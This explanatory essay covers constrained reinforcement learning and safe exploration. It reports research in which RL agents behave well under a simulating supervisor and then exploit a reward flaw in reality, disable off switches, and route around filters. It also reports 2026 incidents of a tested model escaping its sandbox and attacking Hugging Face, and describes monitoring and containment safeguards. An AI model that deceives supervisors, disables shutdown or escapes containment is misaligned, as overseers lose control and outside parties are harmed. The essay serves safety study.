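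Whether an agent learns to get around a filter depends partly on its learning algorithm, according to *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021). The paper adds one function, P_A(a | π, s), to the standard Markov decision process. It gives the probability that the environment receives action a when an agent with policy π is in state s. Without a filter, this is π(a | s), the probability that the agent chooses a. Because the function can depend on the whole policy, it also covers a supervisor who simulates the agent beforehand or inspects its neural network. *Discovering Agents* (2022) redrew the paper's diagram of the process to make clear that the agent observes the state but not the result of the modification.

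An agent can adapt to a filter in two ways. It can steer towards states where the filter interferes less, for instance by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch. It can also adopt a policy that the filter is more likely to let through, such as one that looks harmless on inspection.

Langlois and Everitt compared four algorithms, which differ in how they judge what will happen after an action:

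- Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the best available action at the next step.
- Virtual Sarsa assumes that the next action will come from the agent's own policy.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually reached the environment, after any change by the filter.
- Evolution strategies try out whole policies, with no step-by-step predictions, and favour those with the highest total reward.

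Suppose an action leads to a state where the best next move is worth 10, but nine times out of ten a filter replaces that move with one worth 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, Q-learning values the first action at 0.9 × 10 = 9. Empirical Sarsa values it at 0.9 × (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2) = 2.52. If a detour around the filter is worth 5, Empirical Sarsa will learn to take it, while Q-learning will keep choosing the first action.

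Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa eventually learn the policy that would be best if there were no filter. Empirical Sarsa, if it settles on a policy, accounts for filtering at later steps but not for filtering of the current action. An algorithm that fully maximises total reward accounts for both.

### A supervisor that runs a simulation first

The main experiment gave an agent the choice of doing a task in simulation or in reality. In simulation, completing the task properly earned 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 1. In reality, they earned 2 and 3. Before letting the agent act in reality, a supervisor simulated its policy. If the agent exploited the flaw in simulation, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent received a reward of −3. To make sure the agent explored both options, the environment switched the agent's choice 10% of the time.

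All 100 training runs of each algorithm produced the same policy. The average rewards below follow from the payoffs, without discounting.

| Algorithm | Chosen task | Behaviour in simulation | Attempted behaviour in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | 0.6 |
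| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the task properly would average 1.8. An agent trained with evolution strategies scored higher by behaving well in simulation and exploiting the flaw once the supervisor had let it through. Langlois and Everitt call this a kind of "treacherous turn", a term for an AI system that cooperates until it is in a position to stop. The algorithm produced this behaviour only by varying policies and favouring the ones that scored well, and the agent had no plan to deceive anyone.

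Langlois and Everitt suggested that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa might be preferable despite their poor scores, because they tried to exploit the flaw openly, so the supervisor could see that the reward was wrong.

They also ran the four algorithms on versions of two environments from Leike and colleagues' suite of safety tests. In one, a supervisor could stop the agent unless it first disabled an off switch. In the other, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions would be random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, because they ignore interference with their actions whether it comes from a supervisor or from drunkenness. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

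Designers can sometimes get the right behaviour for both off switches and whisky by choosing which action Q-learning records. For off switches, they could record the action that reached the environment, so that the agent ignores the change to its action. For whisky, they could record the action the agent proposed, so that the agent treats the change as part of how the environment works and learns to allow for it. This fails if the change depends on anything beyond the agent's choice in the current state, as it does with the supervisor who simulates the whole policy.

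The guarantee that Q-learning will ignore the filter doesn't apply if the filter never fails. The proofs require every action to reach the environment repeatedly from every state, and a Blocker that stops every catastrophe prevents this. The proofs also cover only agents that store their estimates in a table. Saunders and colleagues' Road Runner agent, which found a way of dying that its Blocker didn't recognise, used a neural network and A3C, an algorithm that Langlois and Everitt didn't test.

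An agent that ignores its filter can still be unsafe. If the filter fails to block a harmful action that earns a high reward, a Q-learning agent can learn to take that action.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Suppose the designer of the delivery robot discovers policy B and repairs the detector so that it records B's full cost of 100. A slightly different policy, B′, may earn 8.9 and also have a true cost of 100. If the detector records only 12 of that cost, B′ becomes the new optimum.

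Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, expected agents to keep working around their constraints, and Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* sets out the argument. If a system's best option is X and its programmers penalise X, its next choice may be the option most like X that avoids the penalty. The programmers then penalise that option too, but the problem returns whenever the system becomes able to consider new ones.

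The article imagines an AI with the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. It turns to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that isn't on the prohibited list. After the programmers penalise every psychoactive drug the AI might administer by force, it plans to build a separate machine to administer the drugs, then to pay humans to do so, then to run advertisements for heroin. Each new penalty seems to work for a while. Eventually the AI becomes able to stop the programmers from editing its goal, and it finds a way to alter people's brains directly.

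The argument depends on these conditions:

1. The system chooses actions for their consequences, or searches in some other way that can turn up a close substitute for a blocked option.
2. There are too many possible substitutes for the programmers to be sure that they have described them all.
3. The programmers can't give the system an exact definition of what they value.

The second condition fails in noughts and crosses. If a program must not play in the centre, the programmers can check every other square and confirm that none is equivalent to the centre. The third fails in chess because the rules define a win exactly, so nobody has to keep adding exceptions to the definition of good play.

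The first condition doesn't require much intelligence. The agent in Road Runner learned by trial and error, and all three conditions held because dying still earned extra points and there were many ways to die. The later steps of the happiness story assume much more, including an AI that understands drugs, plans research and can resist its programmers, and evidence from Atari doesn't support that part of the argument.

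Yudkowsky also noted that when a government bans a profitable practice, businesses often adopt a similar one that is barely legal. He concluded that AI systems should choose from a set of approved strategies instead of from everything that nobody has yet forbidden. A cost function usually allows any behaviour that has no recorded cost. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent is closer to Yudkowsky's proposal, because it leaves unfamiliar kinds of event to its mentor.

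Paul Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", agreed with most of this but saw it as a reason to reject a whole class of designs, those that maximise an explicit goal and use improvised penalties to rule out a few bad solutions. He thought that such a system "looks totally doomed" and that sensible developers would therefore not build one. Yudkowsky suspected that their real disagreement was over whether advanced systems would end up maximising something over a wide range of options, whatever their designers intended.

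This criticism applies to constrained reinforcement learning when designers write the reward and the costs by hand. Ray and colleagues suggested learning the costs from people, which makes them less improvised. But the agent still maximises reward within what the learned costs permit, so it may find and exploit errors in them.

### When exploration is itself learned

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2019 that research like Safety Gym leaves out part of the exploration problem. In epsilon-greedy exploration, he argued, if the policy is safe without the random actions, engineers only have to make sure the environment can tolerate those actions. But when an agent learns how to explore, a single policy decides both what to try and how to earn reward, so engineers can't check the two separately.

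Hubinger's main worry was what such an agent would explore for. Suppose an agent has learned to look for a green arrow in a maze, when its designers wanted it to reach the end. In a larger maze, it may explore skilfully to find the arrow, but it has no reason to try both the arrow and the end to find out which one its designers meant. Hubinger calls the first kind of exploration capability exploration, because it helps the agent pursue the goal it already has. He calls the second kind objective exploration, because it would produce information that helps correct the goal.

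*Exploring safe exploration* restated the argument more clearly, using a distinction borrowed from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. Within-episode exploration means learning about the current situation to do well in it, such as by looking around a new maze. Across-episode exploration means trying different behaviour in different training episodes to find out what earns reward. Ordinary training encourages within-episode exploration, but developers have to add across-episode exploration deliberately, because an experiment that helps in later episodes may lower the reward in the current one.

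Hubinger thought current safe exploration research was really about making across-episode exploration less harmful. He wanted researchers to also ask whether such exploration improves an agent's goal or only its ability to pursue the goal it has. He saw constrained reinforcement learning as mostly another way of specifying the objective, because he counted the constraints as part of it. If he is right, a policy can satisfy its constraints throughout training without having learned the goal its designers intended.

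Shah disagreed with much of this. He replied that in the algorithms used with Safety Gym, a procedure written by humans does the exploration across episodes, and the policy doesn't decide what would be worth learning. He also didn't think that Safety Gym's policies had internal goals that could differ from the training objective. The constrained algorithms were meant to improve exploration, for instance by stopping an agent from hitting a wall again because it had forgotten the last time.

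They also disagreed about what "safe exploration" should mean. Shah said that machine learning researchers already used the term to mean preventing accidental mistakes, and that a second meaning would cause confusion. He accepted that this definition makes little sense for very powerful systems, because it takes the viewpoint of an engineer outside the system. Hubinger doubted that "accidental mistake" was a meaningful concept. Shah asked for an example of improving across-episode exploration that wouldn't also count as preventing an accidental mistake, and Hubinger said he wasn't sure how to give one.

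Aray, who had worked on Safety Gym, expected episodes to become obsolete, since people learn without them, and expected the two kinds of exploration to then merge. Hubinger accepted this but said his main problem would remain, because an agent with a goal would still explore only in ways that serve that goal.

None of them offered an experiment, and Safety Gym couldn't have settled the question. Its scores measure the reward and cost an agent collects, and two agents with different goals can collect the same amounts. Hubinger's objection therefore matters more for systems that plan and learn after deployment than for the robots in the benchmark.

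### Where constraints hold

A filter can be hard to get around when the harm is easy to recognise. In Pong, the Blocker stopped even an agent trained to seek the forbidden zone. But that agent had learned to do this in a modified game, so Pong was a weaker test than Road Runner of whether reward can teach an agent to find gaps in the filter.

Better measurement also narrows the gap between true and recorded harm. The table shows the most rewarding mixture of policies A and B, again with a budget of 25, as the detector improves.

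| Share of B's cost recorded | Trips on which the robot follows B | True average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100 |
| 25% | 100% | 100 |
| 50% | 44% | 47 |
| 80% | 27% | 30 |
| 100% | 21% | 25 |

An imperfect detector can therefore prevent most of the excess harm. But the first improvements to the detector don't reduce harm, because B stays within the budget until the detector records more than a quarter of B's cost. The table assumes that the robot has only these two policies. If B′ is available and the detector still misses most of the cost of B′, the robot will switch to B′.

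Safety Gym avoids measurement errors for the hazards it counts, because the simulator tracks every object's position and uses it to record violations. A robot therefore can't hide a collision. This makes Safety Gym a fair test of whether an algorithm can obey a known constraint, which is what OpenAI said it was for. A good score doesn't show that the same algorithm would be safe with a faulty detector, and Ray and colleagues never claimed that their robots represented agents that could outwit a supervisor.

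"AI Safety Gridworlds" (Leike et al., 2017) treats safe exploration as a separate problem from reward gaming and from behaviour when a supervisor is absent. It has one environment for safe exploration and others for the other two problems. It also scores each agent with a performance measure that the agent never sees, so researchers can tell when a high reward comes from unwanted behaviour.

AI developers reported in 2026 that language models trained with reward had evaded the restrictions placed on them, so evasion is no longer confined to small test environments.

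## Has the method been used to train language models and agents?

Researchers have trained language models with constrained reinforcement learning since 2023, using much the same algorithm that OpenAI tested on the robots in Safety Gym. In 2019, Ray and colleagues listed question-answering systems among the uses that would need safety constraints, because such a system could mislead someone in a medical emergency. They also suggested learning costs from human data, which Dai, Pan and colleagues did in *Safe RLHF* (2023).

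### Two ratings for every answer

Developers often finish training a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a neural network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

A single comparison asks people to judge two qualities at once. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is safer, so the preferred answer depends on how each person weighs the two. Safe RLHF collects the judgements separately:

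1. The language model writes three to six answers to each prompt. Crowdworkers label an answer safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm.
2. The crowdworkers compare the answers in pairs and rank each pair twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
3. A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings.
4. A cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels.
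5. The language model trains to earn a high reward while keeping its average cost within a limit. A Lagrange multiplier balances the two.

Under the reward model's assumption, people prefer answer A to answer B with probability σ(R(A) − R(B)), where R is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If A scores 2 points more than B, people should prefer it about 88% of the time. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change the probabilities.

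Rankings are not enough to set costs, because they show which of two answers is more harmful but not whether either is acceptable. Dai and colleagues used the safety labels to fix a zero point. They assigned a cost of 0 to an imagined answer on the boundary between safe and unsafe, and trained the cost model to score harmful answers above 0 and harmless ones below. By the model's estimate, an answer with a cost of 2 has an 88% chance of being harmful.

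Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as a cost of at most 0 for every answer to every prompt. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, so they limited the average instead:

average cost + m ≤ 0,

where m is a margin that the designer chooses. Unlike in Safety Gym, costs here can be negative, so a harmless answer can offset a harmful one. With m = 0, nine answers that cost −1 each make room for one that costs 9. A larger margin makes the limit stricter, but it still doesn't protect any individual answer.

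The training algorithm was PPO-Lagrangian, which *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) traces to the Safety Gym paper. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced the separate ratings, had tried the algorithm on the same language model a few months earlier.

### Three rounds with a small model

The model was Alpaca-7B, a small chat model that wrote harmful answers to about half of the test prompts. Dai and colleagues ran the whole procedure three times. Before the second and third rounds, researchers tried to provoke harmful answers, a practice called red-teaming, and added the successful prompts to the training data.

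Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca's answers harmful before training and 2.45% after the third round. Human judges also compared the final model directly with Alpaca, and Dai and colleagues converted the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. The final model scored 364 points higher than Alpaca for helpfulness and 238 higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, judges would prefer its answers about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. By the third round the model was within its limit, so training concentrated on keeping it there and making it more helpful.

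In the third round, the cost model misclassified about one test answer in seven, and a language model can learn to write harmful answers that the cost model misses. But people judged the answers behind the 2.45% figure, so exploitation of the cost model can't explain the improvement. A more serious limitation is that the team assembled its own test prompts, partly around the same 14 categories and partly from the red-teaming rounds, so the result is weak evidence about harms outside those categories. Safe RLHF also handled only single exchanges, whereas harm can build up over a long conversation.

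Crowdworkers agreed with each other more often when they rated helpfulness and safety separately (69% and 66.5% of the time, respectively) than when they gave one overall preference (61.7%). Dai and colleagues trained a model on the overall preferences, and it became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF.

They then compared the constraint with a fixed penalty, using seven penalty weights from 0.01 to 100. Harmlessness suffered at weights of 0.5 or less, and helpfulness suffered at weights of 5 or more. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but GPT-4 judged the improvements smaller than those from Safe RLHF. A weight between those tested might have done better, but finding it would have required more training runs. This supports Ray and colleagues' practical argument that a designer can't work out the right penalty in advance.

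### Newer constraints for language models

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same scheme to models that take images as well as text. It updates the logarithm of the multiplier λ:

ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · J_C,

where α is a learning rate and J_C is a moving average of the measured cost. If λ is 1, α is 0.1 and J_C is 2, the multiplier rises to about 1.22. It can shrink towards zero but never becomes negative. The method also divides the training signal by 1 + λ, so a multiplier of 4 gives reward 20% of the weight and cost 80%. A large multiplier therefore changes the balance between the two without making every update larger.

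Other successors changed the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the finished model will meet its limit. Its own method, HC-RLHF, requires the limit to hold with high probability. Suppose the limit is zero and a model's cost averages −0.1 over 100 test answers, with a standard deviation of 2. A 95% upper bound on the true average is about 0.23, so the model fails. With the same average and standard deviation over 10,000 answers, the bound falls to about −0.07 and the model passes. More test data makes the estimate more certain, but it doesn't correct a learned cost model's mistakes.

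*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor, RAD, which constrains the distribution of costs instead of their average. In the simplest version, the model must be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given cost. If the reference model's answers all cost 0, a model with nine answers at −1 and one at 9 has the same average but violates the constraint, because it sometimes exceeds 0. This prevents very safe answers from offsetting harmful ones, provided that the reference model is acceptable.

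*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. Ray and colleagues' objection is weaker if the penalty applies only to cost above the limit, because the designer then only has to guess a high enough value. In the earlier delivery robot example, with an average cost budget of 25, any such penalty above 4/35 per unit makes the robot take the short route on 4/7 of its trips, which is the best feasible policy.

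### Rules in ordinary language

All of these methods need people to label harmful answers, but people usually express prohibitions as rules, such as "Do not reveal private data". *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) sets out a way to connect such rules to a constrained Markov decision process. The state is the text so far, and an action adds the next word or part of a word. Each rule has its own cost function and its own limit, so obeying one rule can't make up for breaking another.

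Some earlier systems used a language model to interpret rules that people had written. Chua and colleagues wanted the agent to learn the rules from good and bad examples, along with the reward. In a text adventure, picking up a key is a good example and drinking poison is a bad one. Unlike the good examples that Scobee and Sastry relied on, bad examples can show a prohibition that nobody has had a reason to break, and people can write them down without doing harm.

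This is still difficult. In one of Chua and colleagues' examples of a bad answer, a user asks for the capital of France, and the language model answers Berlin and calls the user an idiot. A learner would need further examples to tell whether the answer was unacceptable because it was false, because it was insulting, or both.

Chua and colleagues trained the policy with a modified version of Constrained Policy Optimization and tested the approach in a text-based navigation task. The agent broke fewer constraints after the danger zones moved. A small language model, a compressed version of BERT, broke none after they used the learned constraints to fine-tune it. They presented this as a proof of concept. Avoiding danger zones is a much simpler rule than protecting someone's privacy.

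They also argued that constraints reduce reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward by unintended means, because training penalises or rules out any reward gained by breaking a rule. This applies only to violations that the learned cost function detects.

### Harm after training instead of during it

Safety Gym counted every unsafe step a robot took while learning. Dai and colleagues instead judged their finished models, and they used harmful answers produced during training as examples to train the cost model. Red-teamers worked to produce more of them. This is a reasonable way to train a chat model, since the public doesn't see the answers it gives during training. Crowdworkers do have to read them, however, so Dai and colleagues organised regular meetings to protect the workers' mental health.

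Some later methods need no trial and error. "Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation" describes SafeDPO, which solves the constrained problem by learning directly from labelled examples. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model writes each answer. Both methods keep the constraint from the 2019 formalism, but they don't address safe exploration, because the language model doesn't explore.

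Roboticists such as Vignola and colleagues still work on the original problem, which now also arises with language models that act as agents. An agent that can run code or use online tools can do harm during training, whereas a chat model's harmful answer is only text until someone uses it.

### The real world in training

Ray and colleagues predicted in 2019 that developers would move reinforcement learning from simulators into the real world because complex systems, and people's interactions with AI, would be too hard to simulate. In 2026, training and testing did affect the real world, but in the best-known cases the developer had been trying to keep its agents isolated.

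In July an OpenAI model under test escaped its sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI responded in August by slowing down its AI training (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026; ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might have critical cyberattack capabilities.

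OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company also expanded monitoring of agents that use tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, it expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring increased the computing needed to run the covered models by 20%.

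In September, OpenAI paused training on its most capable models after an agent contacted a public chatbot, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks but said the decision was unrelated to any security incident.

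In October 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that risks now emerge earlier, during AI development. The 2019 forecast was therefore right that harm during training would matter outside robotics. However, it was wrong about what developers would want, at least in OpenAI's case, since *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, states that the responsible approach for now is to train its most advanced models without live internet access.

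### Safeguards around a training run

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers should have to document the safety of any advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use them, and OpenAI described the same rigour as an aspiration for AI. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* lists safeguards of these kinds:

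- Alignment training should avoid rewarding agents for cheating. Developers check the training data and penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. Automated graders don't see the model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its intentions from monitors.
- Containment keeps agents inside their sandboxes. Developers repeatedly attack the sandboxes and the systems around them to find weaknesses, then repair them.
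- Monitoring looks for misaligned actions as they happen. An alert reaches a person on call and automatically pauses the run, and the developer keeps records that nobody can alter.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should stop.

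OpenAI's monitoring resembles the Blocker in the Atari experiments in that it is meant to miss very few bad actions, which usually means more false alarms. But the Blocker replaced one action and let the game continue, whereas OpenAI's alert stops the run so that people can investigate. Stopping the run makes sense when an action may be part of a longer plan, because blocking one step wouldn't reveal the rest.

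OpenAI relies more heavily on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less certain that a model is aligned. After the Hugging Face incident, it warned against relying on sandboxes alone. A cost budget could in principle add another layer by training the agent itself to avoid recorded violations. The penalty for exploiting a test environment already does something similar, although neither The Indian Express nor IT之家 mentions a separate cost limit or a multiplier that adjusts to meet one.

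This omission is weak evidence about OpenAI's practice, because companies publish little about how they train their closed models, and "alignment training" could include a learned cost model like the one in Safe RLHF.
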